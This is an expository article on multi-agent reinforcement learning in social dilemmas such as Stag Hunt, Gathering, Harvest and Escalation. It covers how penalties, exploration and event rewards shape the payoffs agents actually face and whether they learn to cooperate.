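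With more actions, the agents may leave the action that looked best at first and still not reach the best equilibrium. Claus and Boutilier's climbing game gives both agents 11 for the best pair of actions (a, a), 7 for (b, b) and 5 for (c, c), with −30 for any mismatch of a and b. Against a random partner, a averages −6.3, b averages −5.7 and c averages 1.7, so both agents start with c. One of them then finds that b yields 6 against a partner playing c, and the other follows it to b. They stop there because if only one of them switched to a, both would get −30. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat found in *A study of FMQ heuristic in cooperative multi-agent games* that independent Q-learners reached (a, a) in only 12% of 500 trials.

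Much newer methods have the same weakness. When *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) added a penalty for mismatched actions to a coordination game, every baseline's success dropped sharply. In *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), agents coordinated more reliably on cooperative benchmarks when they gave extra weight to good outcomes than when they maximised average reward.

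### Exploration can matter as much as the penalty

Learners can avoid the worse equilibrium even when the penalty is 100. In *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) trained pairs of independent Q-learners on the penalty game and tuned their exploration. The pairs found an equilibrium worth 10 in all trials at $k = 0$ and in 97% of trials at $k = -100$.

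Matignon and colleagues' agents chose each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$. At a high temperature $\tau$ the choice is almost random, and at a low one the agent nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value $Q$. The temperature started at 5,000 and shrank by a fixed factor after every round. The researchers varied only this factor and ran 1,000 trials of 3,000 rounds for each setting. The middle column is calculated from the factor.

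| Temperature factor per round | Rounds until the temperature falls to 25 | Trials ending at an equilibrium worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 527 | 61.7% |
| 0.995 | 1,057 | 84% |
| 0.997 | 1,763 | 96.6% |
| 0.998 | 2,646 | 73.4% |

The softmax formula suggests why slow cooling works. If the partner plays a slightly more often than c, then a is the better choice, and much better when $k = -100$. The agent shifts from c to a, which gives its partner the same reason to shift. If the estimates keep up with the partner's behaviour, this feedback becomes strong enough at a temperature of about 25 that the agents stop playing one of the two good actions. They can then no longer trigger the penalty by mismatching, and only have to choose between a reward of 10 and a reward of 2. With a cooling factor of 0.9, they reach that temperature after only about 50 rounds. With 0.998, the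 temperature is still about 12 when the trial ends, so many pairs are probably still settling.

A Stag Hunt offers no such escape. In the penalty game, playing a against a partner who plays b carries no penalty, but a lone stag hunter is penalized precisely when its partner plays safe. The more often one agent plays safe, the worse hunting becomes for the other. If mutual defection is risk-dominant, agents that start with random play and slowly reduce their exploration begin below the threshold and stay there. The 97% is therefore weak evidence of how well patient exploration would do on the stag board.

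Matignon and colleagues also tested a game with several states, in which the penalty had a clearer effect. The first agent can take a safe branch that ends in a reward of 7 or a risky branch that can end in a higher reward. On the risky branch, both agents must pick the same action to get the higher reward, and they receive a penalty if they don't. With exploration held constant, independent Q-learners learned to reach the best outcome in all 200 trials without a penalty, but in only 6% of trials with a penalty of 100. In the other 94%, they took the safe branch.

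### Lowering S in the matrix Stag Hunt

Two groups lowered $S$ in a one-step Stag Hunt and kept the other payoffs fixed. Peysakhovich and Lerer set $R = 2$ and $T = P = 1$. They trained many pairs of policy-gradient agents with softmax policies, starting from random values, and averaged the pairs' behaviour at the end of training. How often selfish pairs learned to hunt depended on $S$, and they generally did badly.

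With these payoffs, $p^* = (1-S)/(2-S)$, which is 1/2 at $S = 0$, 2/3 at $S = -1$ and 0.857 at $S = -5$. Mutual foraging is therefore risk-dominant whenever hunting alone carries a penalty. On the stag board, where the joint reward is 5, it becomes risk-dominant only when the penalty exceeds 3.

Tang and colleagues used $R = 4$, $T = 3$ and $P = 1$. Subtracting 2 from both $R$ and $T$ gives Peysakhovich and Lerer's game and leaves fear and greed unchanged. The two experiments therefore tested different algorithms on strategically equivalent games. Both found less cooperation as $S$ fell.

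Tang and colleagues ran ten random seeds at each value of $S$ from −5 to −100, which is enough to show that cooperation is rare but too few to measure how rare. If 1% of runs succeed, ten runs will contain no success about 90% of the time, so the results can hardly be used to distinguish the effect of a penalty of 50 from that of 100. The evidence for the size of the effect at very low $S$ comes mainly from the mathematics of the basins.

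### Why random play on a board teaches agents to avoid the stag

On Peysakhovich and Lerer's board, a joint capture gives each agent a reward of 5, and an agent that meets the stag alone loses $g$. They trained the agents with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, for 200,000 episodes averaging about 250 steps. A neural network took an image of the whole board as input, and a small bonus for varied behaviour kept the agents exploring.

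In the one-step game, an untrained agent cooperates about half the time. On the board, it merely wanders. Suppose the partner is equally likely to be on any of the 25 squares. An agent that meets the stag then has company 4% of the time, and the meeting earns on average

$$0.04 \times 5 - 0.96\,g = 0.2 - 0.96\,g.$$

This is negative for any penalty above about 0.21. The calculation is crude, but it shows how far a new pair is from the point where cooperation becomes worthwhile. Even with a penalty of 1, cooperation is worthwhile in the single-encounter reading only if the partner joins at least a third of the hunts, and a partner that moves randomly joins about one in 25.

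The stag adds to the problem by moving towards the nearer agent, which makes that agent the more likely one to step on it during random play. A joint capture happens only if the other agent happens to move onto the same square at the same time. Peysakhovich and Lerer say that the chased agent therefore learns to avoid the stag. Its partner then has even fewer chances to take part in a capture.

Raising $g$, the penalty for hunting alone, led to less coordination in the experiments. Each pair of agents tended to learn either to always hunt or to never hunt, because these are the joint policies that matter on this board. The penalty therefore affects the average payoff over many pairs mainly by changing the share of pairs that learn to hunt. A designer who trains only one pair may see no effect from a larger penalty until the pair's whole strategy switches.

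Early play pushes agents away from the stag, but they can still learn to hunt it together. The *AllenAct* pairs did so at penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2, even though meeting the stag during random play loses reward on average at each of these values. The stag keeps moving toward the agents, so they sometimes capture it together by accident even after they have begun to avoid it.

In Peysakhovich and Lerer's Harvest game, a young plant gives 1 point to whoever picks it, and a mature one gives 2 points to both agents. Waiting for plants to mature is a high-reward equilibrium, but an agent that waits may lose the plant to a partner that doesn't. Random agents often step on mature plants by chance, so they receive the reward for waiting without having to plan for it. Changing how long plants stay young does not alter the payoffs at either equilibrium, but it changes how often random agents receive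 the larger reward, which affects whether they learn to wait.

Matignon and colleagues used a pursuit task that resembles a grid version of the penalty game. Two predators on a 10×10 board each gain 10 if one steps onto the prey while the other stands next to it. Each loses 50 if one attacks without support or if they collide. Independent Q-learners caught the fewest prey of the four algorithms tested. They also received the fewest penalties, 2,325 over the last 1,000 trials. A learner built to ignore bad outcomes received 6,109 but caught more prey. We would expect few captures and few penalties from agents that have learned to keep away. But Matignon and colleagues did not vary the penalty, and they suspect that exploration also kept disrupting what the independent learners had learned.

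A more recent grid experiment suggests that the harm depends on what triggers the penalty. *Coordination Matters* (2026) trained five agents to divide up 12 tasks on a 10×6 grid, with and without a penalty of 1 for each agent that lost out in a conflict with another. The penalty reduced the frequency of conflicts by 3.8% for independent Q-learners and by 22.4% for the method that improved most, while the return from the task itself changed by less than 0.4%. Agents could avoid this penalty by staying out of each other's way, without giving up the joint reward as they do when they avoid the stag.

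### A run in which the larger penalty did better

Nesterov-Rappoport, in an undergraduate thesis, got the opposite result when he trained deep Q-networks on the stag board. With a penalty of 0.5, the agents learned quickly for about 250 episodes, then levelled off at an average reward of around 100 per episode. With a penalty of 1, they learned more slowly at first and also levelled off, but their reward began to climb again halfway through training. Their best episodes passed 200, compared with about 150 with the smaller penalty.

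He inferred from the reward totals, not from a count of captures, that the agents were hunting, since no agent can collect plants fast enough to earn that much. In his reading, the agents with the smaller penalty teamed up only when the stag happened to approach, while those with the larger penalty learned to seek it out.

His explanation is that playing safe also carries a risk, and that agents may turn to cooperation if they lose too much by failing to cooperate. The board makes this possible, because the stag chases foragers too and a forager it catches pays the same penalty. Suppose a forager pays $g$ a fraction $h$ as often as a lone hunter does. In the single-encounter reading, $T$ and $P$ both become $1 - hg$, and the threshold becomes

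$$p^* = \frac{1+(1-h)g}{5+g}.$$

Raising $g$ lowers this threshold only if $h$ is above 0.8, which means foragers would have to be caught almost as often as agents that walk into the stag on purpose. That may be true of beginners, but an agent that keeps moving away is never caught, and the late climb came long after the agents had learned to dodge.

Chance is a simpler explanation. The thesis plots one learning curve for each penalty, and two runs with the same penalty can easily end at different equilibria. A software library also tuned the learning settings, so the runs may have differed in more than the penalty. Nesterov-Rappoport warns that the outcomes depend heavily on the starting arrangement and may not recur. In his one-step games, simple Q-learners cooperated about 15% of the time in the low-risk version and never in the high-risk one. Those games varied $T$ and $P$ but not $S$,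 so they do not test the effect of this penalty.

A proper test would train many pairs at each penalty with identical settings, and count joint captures and lone encounters separately. Detecting a rise from 50% to 80% in the share of pairs that hunt would take about 40 pairs per penalty. A second version could keep the stag still, so that only agents that walk onto it are penalized. If Nesterov-Rappoport's explanation is right, the larger penalty should increase hunting when the stag chases foragers but not when it stands still.

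## How rewards for single events become payoffs for whole strategies

The code specifies event rewards, which an agent receives for a single event such as a joint capture. The payoffs $R$, $S$, $T$ and $P$ are what a whole strategy earns over an episode against another whole strategy, so they also depend on distances, respawn times, discounting and skill. The calculations so far used event rewards as payoffs, setting $S=-1$ for a penalty of 1 on the stag board and $R=5$ for a joint capture worth 5.

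A made-up example shows how much they can matter. Suppose a forager reaches a plant every 3 steps, two hunters catch the stag together every 8 steps, and a hunter with a foraging partner blunders into the stag every 4 steps. A reward of $x$ that arrives every $k$ steps adds up to a discounted return of

$$\frac{x\,\gamma^k}{1-\gamma^k}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards of 5 and 1 and a penalty of 1, this gives $R \approx 60$, $T = P \approx 33$ and $S \approx -24$. (This ignores that a forager has the plants to itself while its partner hunts, which would raise $T$.) The payoff for hunting together is less than twice the payoff for foraging, although the reward for a stag is five times the reward for a plant. The cooperation threshold $p^*$ is 0.68, compared with 0.33 in the single-encounter reading, so foraging is now risk-dominant, although the rewards are the same. If a joint capture took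 15 steps, $R$ would fall below $P$ and the game would no longer be a social dilemma.

The payoffs also depend on what the lone hunter does. If it waits beside the stag without touching it, it earns 0 instead of −24, and the threshold drops to 0.55. If it picks plants until its partner heads for the stag, it gives up almost nothing by being willing to hunt, and fear nearly disappears. Leibo and colleagues point out that agents on a board choose only roughly at the same time, so each can see what the other is starting to do and respond.

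### Measuring an empirical payoff matrix

Leibo and colleagues estimate these payoffs with empirical game-theoretic analysis, which treats a few trained policies as the only choices in the game.

1. Choose a measurable behaviour that separates cooperation from defection, such as how often an agent attacks.
2. Train agents under conditions that produce a lot of this behaviour, and others under conditions that produce little.
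3. Set two cut-offs. If the behaviour is attacking, policies below the lower cut-off count as cooperative and policies above the higher one as defecting. Policies in between belong to neither group.
4. Draw one cooperative and one defecting policy for each player, and play an episode of every pairing.
5. Record what each player earned in the matching cell of a two-by-two table. Draw new policies and repeat until the averages settle.
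6. Check whether the averages satisfy the inequalities for a social dilemma, and calculate fear, greed and the threshold from them.

In symbols, let $V^{XY}$ be the expected return of a player who uses a policy of type $X$ against a partner who uses type $Y$, from a given starting state. Then

$$R = V^{CC}, \qquad S = V^{CD}, \qquad T = V^{DC}, \qquad P = V^{DD}.$$

Leibo and colleagues define a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game with a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting ones, for which these four values form a social dilemma from at least one starting state. A label such as "Stag Hunt" therefore describes a game and two sets of policies, and the label for the same board could change if the agents were more skilful. The matrix also covers only two kinds of policy, so a third kind might do better than both.

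### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues applied the method to two games. In Gathering, two agents collect apples that are worth 1 point each and reappear after a fixed delay. Each agent can also fire a beam in front of it, and two hits remove the other agent from the board for a fixed time. Tagging a rival earns no reward and takes no points from the victim, so the list of rewards gives no apparent reason to fight.

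The researchers varied the two delays and trained independent deep Q-networks for 40 million steps, in episodes of 1,000 steps. They measured aggression by how often agents fired while both were on the board. Agents became highly aggressive when apples were slow to reappear or a tagged agent stayed away long, and were less aggressive when apples were plentiful or removal was brief. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When an agent's aggression changed, it almost always increased.

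A rough calculation shows why an agent might remove its rival. Suppose an agent can pick up at most one apple every two steps, and apples reappear at a total rate of 0.4 per step. Two peaceful agents then collect 0.2 each per step, while an agent alone collects 0.4. Removing the rival for 25 steps therefore gains an agent five extra apples, but removing it for 5 steps gains only one, which may not make up for the time spent aiming. If apples reappear at a rate of 1 or more per step, both agents are already collecting as fast as they can, and neither gains anything by removing the other.

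To compute the payoff matrices, Leibo and colleagues took cooperative policies learned in settings with plentiful apples and brief removal, and defecting policies learned in settings with scarce apples and long removal. They then played these policies against each other across the range of settings. Most of the resulting social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. $T$ was higher than $R$ because an agent that removes a peaceful rival has the apples to itself. $P$ was higher than $S$ because two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent with an aggressive rival gets no time alone.

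Wolfpack explicitly rewards cooperation. Two wolves chase a prey, and when either one touches it, every wolf within a set distance, the capture radius, receives a reward, which is larger if both wolves are within that distance. Raising the ratio of the team reward to the lone reward increased the average number of wolves present at a capture. Widening the capture radius had the same effect, because it makes the team reward easier to earn without changing either reward. The wolves learned to cooperate in two ways. Either they met first and then hunted together, or the wolf that found the prey waited for the other before attacking. Across the settings, the measured payoff matrices included Prisoner's Dilemmas, Stag Hunts and games of Chicken.

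Both games can therefore produce a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the payoff matrix alone mattered, we would expect changes in how agents learn to have similar effects in both games. Two changes did. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because tagging a rival brings rewards only later, when the agent collects apples in the rival's absence. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience defected less in both games, perhaps because they had more practice at dodging the beam in Gathering and at coordinating in Wolfpack.

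Larger neural networks made agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that defecting takes more skill than cooperating in Gathering, but less in Wolfpack. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival with a beam is difficult, while picking apples in peace hardly depends on what the rival does. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is simpler than hunting together, which requires each wolf to keep track of its partner.

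Remeasuring the matrix with the larger networks might capture some of this difference, since better aim would raise $T$ in Gathering and better teamwork would raise $R$ in Wolfpack. But the matrix comes from agents that have finished learning, so it doesn't show how hard each policy was to learn. Leibo and colleagues argue that no adjustment to the four payoffs can make up for this.

### A low threshold that still ends in foraging

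The stag hunts of Yasir and colleagues show that payoffs alone can be misleading. Each agent receives one reward per episode: 25 for a joint capture, 2 for a plant or −1 for meeting the stag alone. It then freezes until its partner has also received a reward. Each episode is therefore close to a single encounter with $R=25$, $S=-1$ and $T=P=2$. The threshold is $3/26$, or about 0.12, so an agent should hunt even if it expects its partner to join only one hunt in eight.

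Of the eight versions, FFR, RFR and RRR ended in foraging. The first two letters show whether the agents and the stag start in fixed (F) or random (R) places, and the third shows whether the stag follows the nearest agent (F) or wanders (R). The researchers trained five pairs in each version, for 1,000 rounds of 4,000 steps.

To test whether agents could learn to hunt in the three failed versions, Yasir and colleagues used a curriculum, a sequence of training stages. In the first stage, plants gave no reward and every step carried a penalty of 0.5. After 500 rounds, the researchers restored the plant reward, removed the step penalty and trained the same agents for another 500 rounds. The pairs then earned far more than they could have by foraging. Agents could therefore learn to hunt in all three versions, and those that had learned did not go back to foraging when the plant reward returned.

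In the single-encounter reading, both agents avoiding the stag is still an equilibrium in the first stage, although Yasir and colleagues say that cooperation is the only one. With $T=P=0$ and $S=-1$, an agent whose partner avoids the stag does better by avoiding it too. But the threshold falls to $1/26$, or about 0.04. The penalty per step probably helped as well, because two steps of waiting lose as much reward as one lone encounter with the stag.

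The curriculum also produced the cooperative policies needed for an empirical payoff matrix. The foraging pairs from the original runs served as defectors, and each pairing played 5,000 episodes. The table shows the first agent's average rewards and the thresholds calculated from them.

| Version | R | S | T | P | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event rewards read as payoffs | 25 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0.12 |
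| FFR, measured | 15.29 | 0.49 | 2.02 | 1.98 | 0.10 |
| RFR, measured | 10.76 | 0.45 | 1.95 | 1.93 | 0.14 |
| RRR, measured | 8.38 | 0.42 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 0.19 |

The measured $R$ is well below 25 because even trained hunters often fail. Each agent gets one reward per episode, so the averages imply that two hunters caught the stag together in about 60% of episodes in FFR, 40% in RFR and 30% in RRR. The measured $S$ is positive, even though a hunter loses a point for meeting the stag alone, because hunters with a foraging partner often reached a plant instead. An average of 0.45 means that they reached a plant in about half of the episodes.

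All three matrices are Stag Hunts, and mutual foraging is close to an equilibrium in each because an agent whose partner never hunts can earn at most 2, and the foragers earned at least 1.93.

### Why the agents foraged anyway

Hunting is risk-dominant in all three versions. By the standard definition, foraging is risk-dominant when the threshold is above one half, and here the threshold is between 0.10 and 0.19. With a stag worth 25 and plants worth 2, the penalty for hunting alone would have to exceed 21 before foraging became risk-dominant. Yasir and colleagues call mutual foraging the risk-dominant equilibrium because a forager is safe from an uncooperative partner, but this only shows that foraging has a better worst-case payoff than hunting.

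In a single-encounter game with these thresholds, direct gradient ascent leads to mutual hunting from 93% to 98% of starting points. This large basin of attraction makes it seem even stranger that the agents foraged.

The threshold leaves out how rarely exploring agents reach the stag together. By the earlier estimate for a 5×5 board, an agent that steps onto the stag during random play has company about 4% of the time. With Yasir and colleagues' rewards, it earns on average

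$$0.04 \times 25 - 0.96 \times 1 = 0.04.$$

A plant earns 2, so even a threshold of 0.12 is three times the rate at which a random partner is at the stag. The real rate is probably lower, because a partner that has already found a plant is frozen and can't join. Each agent therefore learns to go for the plants, which makes the other even less likely to find a partner at the stag.

A wandering stag may also move away just as both agents step towards it, which helps explain why even the trained hunters missed so often.

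Yasir and colleagues also ran a test that helps separate fear of an unreliable partner from the difficulty of finding the stag together. They replaced the two learners with a single program that controlled both agents and maximised their combined reward, which was 50 points for a joint capture and 4 for two plants. The program still ended up foraging in the same three versions. A lack of successful hunts to learn from could explain this result, but fear could not, because the program had no partner.

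More training did not help. The researchers searched for better learning settings, including a bonus for varied behaviour, and then trained independent pairs for 12,000 rounds. The pairs still foraged. (The original settings also clipped the training of the agents' value estimates, which may have weakened the effect of a reward as large as 25.)

Yasir and colleagues attribute the failures to the complexity of the environment, meaning how many of its features are random. The results fit this explanation only loosely, since FFR has one random feature and failed, while RRF and FRR each have two and did better. The stag's movement fits the results better, with FRR as the one exception. With five runs per version and no obvious reason for that exception, it is hard to conclude more than that a wandering stag makes hunting harder to learn.

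Peysakhovich and Lerer's fleeing stag, which pairs never learned to hunt, is a more extreme case. Random agents seldom touch the stag, alone or together, so they rarely receive either the reward or the penalty. Adjusting those two values would probably make little difference.

### Payoffs that matter only during learning

We can calculate the value of waiting for a plant to mature in Peysakhovich and Lerer's Harvest game. Picking a young plant gives the picker 1 point, while picking a mature one gives both agents 2 points. Up to four plants grow at once. Each matures at a random time and later dies, with an average life of 20 steps.

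Suppose that $n$ plants appear in an episode and that the agents are quick enough to collect all of them. If both agents wait for plants to mature, each earns 2 points from every plant, so $R = 2n$. If both grab young plants, they split them, so $P = n/2$. If one grabs and the other waits, the first takes everything, so $T = n$ and $S = 0$. A mature plant pays an agent twice as much as a young one, but waiting together pays four times as much as grabbing together, because both agents profit from each mature plant. The threshold is

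$$p^* = \frac{n/2}{n + n/2} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The time that plants spend young appears in none of these payoffs. (This is only approximately true. If plants were young for 19 of their 20 steps, patient agents would sometimes arrive too late.)

The share of a plant's life spent young affects what untrained agents earn, because they pick plants of any age. If plants are young for a quarter of their lives, an untrained agent earns an average of 1.75 points per plant, and its partner receives an average of 1.5 without doing anything. The untrained agent already behaves much like a patient one, so its partner risks little by waiting. If plants are young for nine tenths of their lives, these figures fall to 1.1 and 0.2, and the untrained agent behaves much like one that grabs young plants.

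An empirical payoff matrix made only from finished policies would not show this difference. Adding a row and a column for untrained agents could fix this by showing how each finished policy performs against them.

How much to explore can also be a strategic choice. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) models two foragers that share a lattice and split its rewards. Each has a fixed rate of exploration, so choosing the rates becomes a two-player game. At some equilibria, both foragers stay at the nearby reward or both explore, although their combined reward would be higher if one explored and the other stayed. Switching to that arrangement rarely makes both better off, so most of these dilemmas are unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma.

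### Recent measurements in larger games

Four payoffs are not enough to describe a game with more than two agents, so researchers draw a Schelling diagram, which plots the average payoff of a cooperator and of a defector against the number of other agents that cooperate. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) points out that this method, too, works only if we can divide policies into cooperative and defecting ones and tell from an individual's behaviour which kind it is using.

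Guo and colleagues measured such diagrams for the games in *SocialJax*. They trained cooperators on a reward shared by the whole group and defectors on their own individual rewards, then averaged the results of 30 episodes. For some games, the diagrams differed from what the event rewards suggest.

In Coop Mining, for example, an agent can mine iron alone for 1 point. Gold gives each miner 8 points, but two to four agents have to mine it within three steps of each other. Guo and colleagues class the game as a Stag Hunt, which fits these rewards, since nobody would seem to gain by giving up gold worth 8 for iron worth 1. Yet the measured payoffs showed mainly greed, meaning that a defector earned more than a cooperator when enough of the other agents cooperated. This happened because the cooperators tended to ignore the iron and left it all to the defector.

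Respawn rates help to explain how this is possible. At each step, iron appears on an empty square with probability 0.0004 and gold with probability 0.00016. Suppose that six agents collect all the gold as it appears, always in pairs. Each then earns an average of

$$0.00016 \times 8 \times \tfrac{2}{6} \approx 0.00043$$

points per empty square per step. A single agent that has all the iron to itself earns 0.0004. The eightfold difference in the rewards has almost vanished before we take into account the time that cooperators spend waiting for each other.

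The result also depends on how Guo and colleagues trained their cooperators. Agents that mined gold with others but picked up iron on the way would leave less for a defector, so greed might be lower on the same board with cooperators like these.

In Coins, the measured game differed from its label in the opposite direction. Two players collect coins of two colours. Each coin gives its collector 1 point, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Guo and colleagues class this as a Prisoner's Dilemma because taking the partner's coin always earns a point. But their measurements showed fear, and they report that an agent did better by cooperating when its partner cooperated. We would not expect this from the rewards alone, so it probably results from the particular policies they used.

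Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, measured payoffs using language-model agents instead of trained ones. Five copies of GPT-6-Luna played together, some instructed to care about the group and others only about their own score. The researchers tested every number of cooperators from zero to five, with three random seeds for each number and five trials of up to 400 steps per seed. In OpenHarvest, where apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby, defectors earned more no matter how many of the other agents cooperated, so both fear and greed were present.

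In OpenCleanup, agents earn points only by eating apples, and apples grow only if someone cleans the river. An agent that joined four cooperators earned more by leaving the cleaning to them, so there was greed ($T > R$). But there was no fear ($S > P$), because a lone cleaner among four defectors made some apples grow and earned more than an agent in a group where everyone defected. This is the pattern of Chicken. In the *SocialJax* version of the game, apples grow only if at least three agents clean, so a lone cleaner gets no apples from its work. Apples are the only source of reward in both games, and the difference comes from how much cleaning the river needs.

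These language-model agents followed written roles and did not learn their strategies from the rewards. The measurements therefore show what each role earns, but not which role a learning agent would adopt.

The number of players can also change the payoffs. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained agents in Commons Harvest, where every apple gives a reward of 1 and a patch that loses its last apple never recovers. They started with one agent and added others one at a time, up to seven. With two to four agents, the group kept getting good results in all five training runs. With five or more, the agents ate all the apples quickly, and everyone ended up worse off.

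Willis and colleagues explain that an agent keeps the whole benefit of an apple but shares the loss from slower regrowth with everyone else. In a simple version, when an agent takes an apple from a thin patch, the group loses $L$ future apples that would have been shared equally among $n$ agents. The agent gains 1 and loses $L/n$, so it benefits from taking the apple when $n$ is larger than $L$. A collapse between four and five agents would fit a value of $L$ between 4 and 5. However, larger groups also find it harder to coordinate, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

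Agents with the same rewards can still face different payoffs. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) defines $R$, $S$, $T$ and $P$ separately for each agent, and uses Schelling diagrams to check that its unequal versions of Coins and Harvest are still social dilemmas. In one version of Coins, both agents had the same rewards, but when the first agent took a coin of the second agent's colour, only coins of the first agent's colour appeared for the next 25 steps. When both agents learned selfishly, the first earned less than the second. Each time it took a coin of the second agent's colour, the new coins were ones the second agent could take from it.

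In another experiment, Demir and colleagues made apples in Harvest worth 0.5 to half of the agents and 1.5 to the other half. The agents could also zap each other, which removed the victim for 25 steps and gave no reward. Since apples were the only source of reward, changing their value multiplied all of an agent's payoffs by the same number and left its fear, greed and threshold in the same proportions. An ideal learner would therefore behave the same way at either value. Yet among independent Q-learners, the agents with the less valuable apples zapped others more, which suggests that the size of the rewards affected how they learned.

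## Penalties that grow without a fixed limit

The penalty for hunting the stag alone stays the same throughout a game. In other games, the penalty grows as the agents keep cooperating, and the rules set no limit on it. Researchers and programmers call such rewards unbounded, but they also use that word for a setting that doesn't affect what agents learn.

### What "unbounded" can mean

Gym, a software toolkit that connects games to learning algorithms, has a `reward_range` field that gives the smallest and largest possible rewards. The default is minus infinity to plus infinity, so a game may have an infinite range only because its programmer never set a narrower one. Current versions of Gymnasium, Gym's successor, do not have this field.

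The stag-hunt code in the appendix of Nesterov-Rappoport's thesis sets the reward-range field by hand. For the stag hunt itself, the range runs from the penalty to the stag reward. For Harvest it is 0 to 2, and for a third game, Escalation, it is minus infinity to plus infinity. These values have no effect on a learner that doesn't read them, and they don't limit the rewards. In Harvest, if both agents pick a mature plant on the same turn, the code gives each of them 4 points, twice the declared maximum.

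Incentives change when a single reward can grow during play. In Escalation, the penalty for being left alone is proportional to how long the agents have cooperated, so continuing to cooperate becomes riskier as the game goes on.

An agent's return can also grow with episode length, even if each reward is small. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained single agents in a grid world to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Reaching the goal ended the episode and earned at most 1 point. In one experiment, the agents also received a fixed bonus each time they completed an event such as picking up the key, including repeats. All 20 agents learned to pick up the key repeatedly, about 297 times per episode, for a total bonus of 77. Episode length mattered because an agent could keep collecting the bonus only by not reaching the goal. If longer episodes only multiplied $R$, $S$,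 $T$ and $P$ by the same number, the cooperation threshold would not change.

Discounting limits the present value of both accumulating rewards and a growing penalty. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 at every step has a discounted sum of at most 100. A penalty of $kL$ that arrives after $L$ steps has a present value of $\gamma^L kL$, which never exceeds about $37k$. But an agent that has already cooperated for 100 steps risks the full penalty of $100k$ on its next move.

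### The Escalation game

Peysakhovich and Lerer designed Escalation for two agents on a 5×5 grid with one lit square. If the agents step onto the lit square together, each earns 1 point and a neighbouring square lights up. They can then step onto that one together for another point, and so on. The streak length, $L$, is the number of joint steps in a row. If one agent steps off the path, it loses nothing, but the other agent loses $kL$ points, where $k$ is a multiplier that the experimenter sets.

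In this original version, a broken streak ends the game. Episodes last at most 50 steps, and the agents can see the current streak length. Tang and colleagues set $k$ at 0.9 and let play continue after a break, with a new lit square in a random place. Nesterov-Rappoport's code also lets play continue, and its default $k$ is 0.5. Its agents observe either a picture of the board or the positions of the agents and the lit square, but not the streak length.

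Peysakhovich and Lerer do not specify what happens if both agents leave at once. In the other two versions, neither agent receives a penalty in that case, and the calculations here use the same rule.

Every streak length gives a Nash equilibrium. Suppose both agents plan to take $L$ joint steps and then leave together, so each earns $L$ points. An agent that leaves earlier misses the points for the remaining steps, and one that stays longer is left alone on the lit square and loses $kL$. Neither change increases the agent's score. A 50-step episode therefore has about fifty of these equilibria, from never starting to staying until the end, and the one with the longest streak is payoff-dominant.

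### How much trust each step takes

Consider only the next step of a streak that has reached length $L$. Continuing together earns $R = 1$, continuing alone earns $S = -kL$, and leaving earns $T = P = 0$. Greed is −1 at every length, while fear is $kL$ and grows with each joint step. The general formula for the threshold then gives

$$p^* = \frac{kL}{1+kL}.$$

With $k = 0.9$, an agent should continue only if it thinks its partner will continue with probability above 0.47 at $L = 1$, 0.90 at $L = 10$ and 0.98 at $L = 50$. Leaving becomes risk-dominant once $kL$ exceeds 1, which happens when the streak reaches 2.

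Even a partner that intends to continue may miss the lit square. If it does so with probability $e$, continuing gains $1-e$ and loses $ekL$ on average, so it stops paying at

$$L = \frac{1-e}{ek}.$$

For $k = 0.9$, the limit is about 21 steps if the partner errs 5% of the time and 110 if it errs 1% of the time. Exploration during training also counts as error. An agent that picks one move in ten at random from five options misses the square about 8% of the time, so the limit is about 13 steps.

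Staying past the limit is costly. Under the original rules, against a partner that errs 5% of the time, an agent that leaves at a streak of 21 averages about 7.7 points. An agent that tries to stay for all 50 steps averages about 5.2. (These figures ignore the walk to the first square and assume that the agent itself never slips.)

Future rewards can push the limit up, but only if a partner that continues now is also likely to continue later. With a constant error rate, each step is a worse bet than the one before, so an agent past the limit has no later profit to wait for. Suppose instead that the partner will either leave immediately or stay for $F$ more steps. The agent then stands to gain $F$ points rather than 1, and the trust it needs falls to

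$$\frac{kL}{F+kL}.$$

With $k = 0.9$, this is 0.18 instead of 0.90 at $L = 10$ with 40 steps left, and 0.78 at $L = 40$ with 10 steps left. An agent trying to double its current streak needs $k/(1+k)$, or 0.47, whatever the streak's length.

Being able to start another streak lowers the limit. If an agent can average $\rho$ points per step over many streaks, each further joint step delays the next streak, so the agent forgoes $\rho$ points. The limit becomes $(1-\rho)(1-e)/(ek)$, which drops from 21 to about 11 when $\rho = 0.5$. The same multiplier therefore gives agents less reason to sustain a streak under Tang and colleagues' rules than under the original ones.

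Although the penalty has no fixed limit, the loss over a whole streak may have one. An agent that stays until its partner leaves loses $kL$ of the $L$ points it earned by cooperating, so it finishes with $(1-k)L$. This is never negative if $k$ is below 1. At $k = 0.9$, an agent that always steps onto the lit square therefore does at least as well as one that never starts, but it has reason to leave early because it can keep more of its gains.

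### What the agents learned

Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs on Escalation for 500,000 episodes with the same policy-gradient method they used on the stag board. The average payoff fell quite smoothly as $k$ rose, unlike the all-or-nothing outcomes on the stag board. They attribute the difference to Escalation's many joint policies, which range from short, safe streaks to long, risky ones. The error formula fits this explanation, because doubling $k$ halves the streak length at which continuing is no longer worthwhile but does not rule out cooperation.

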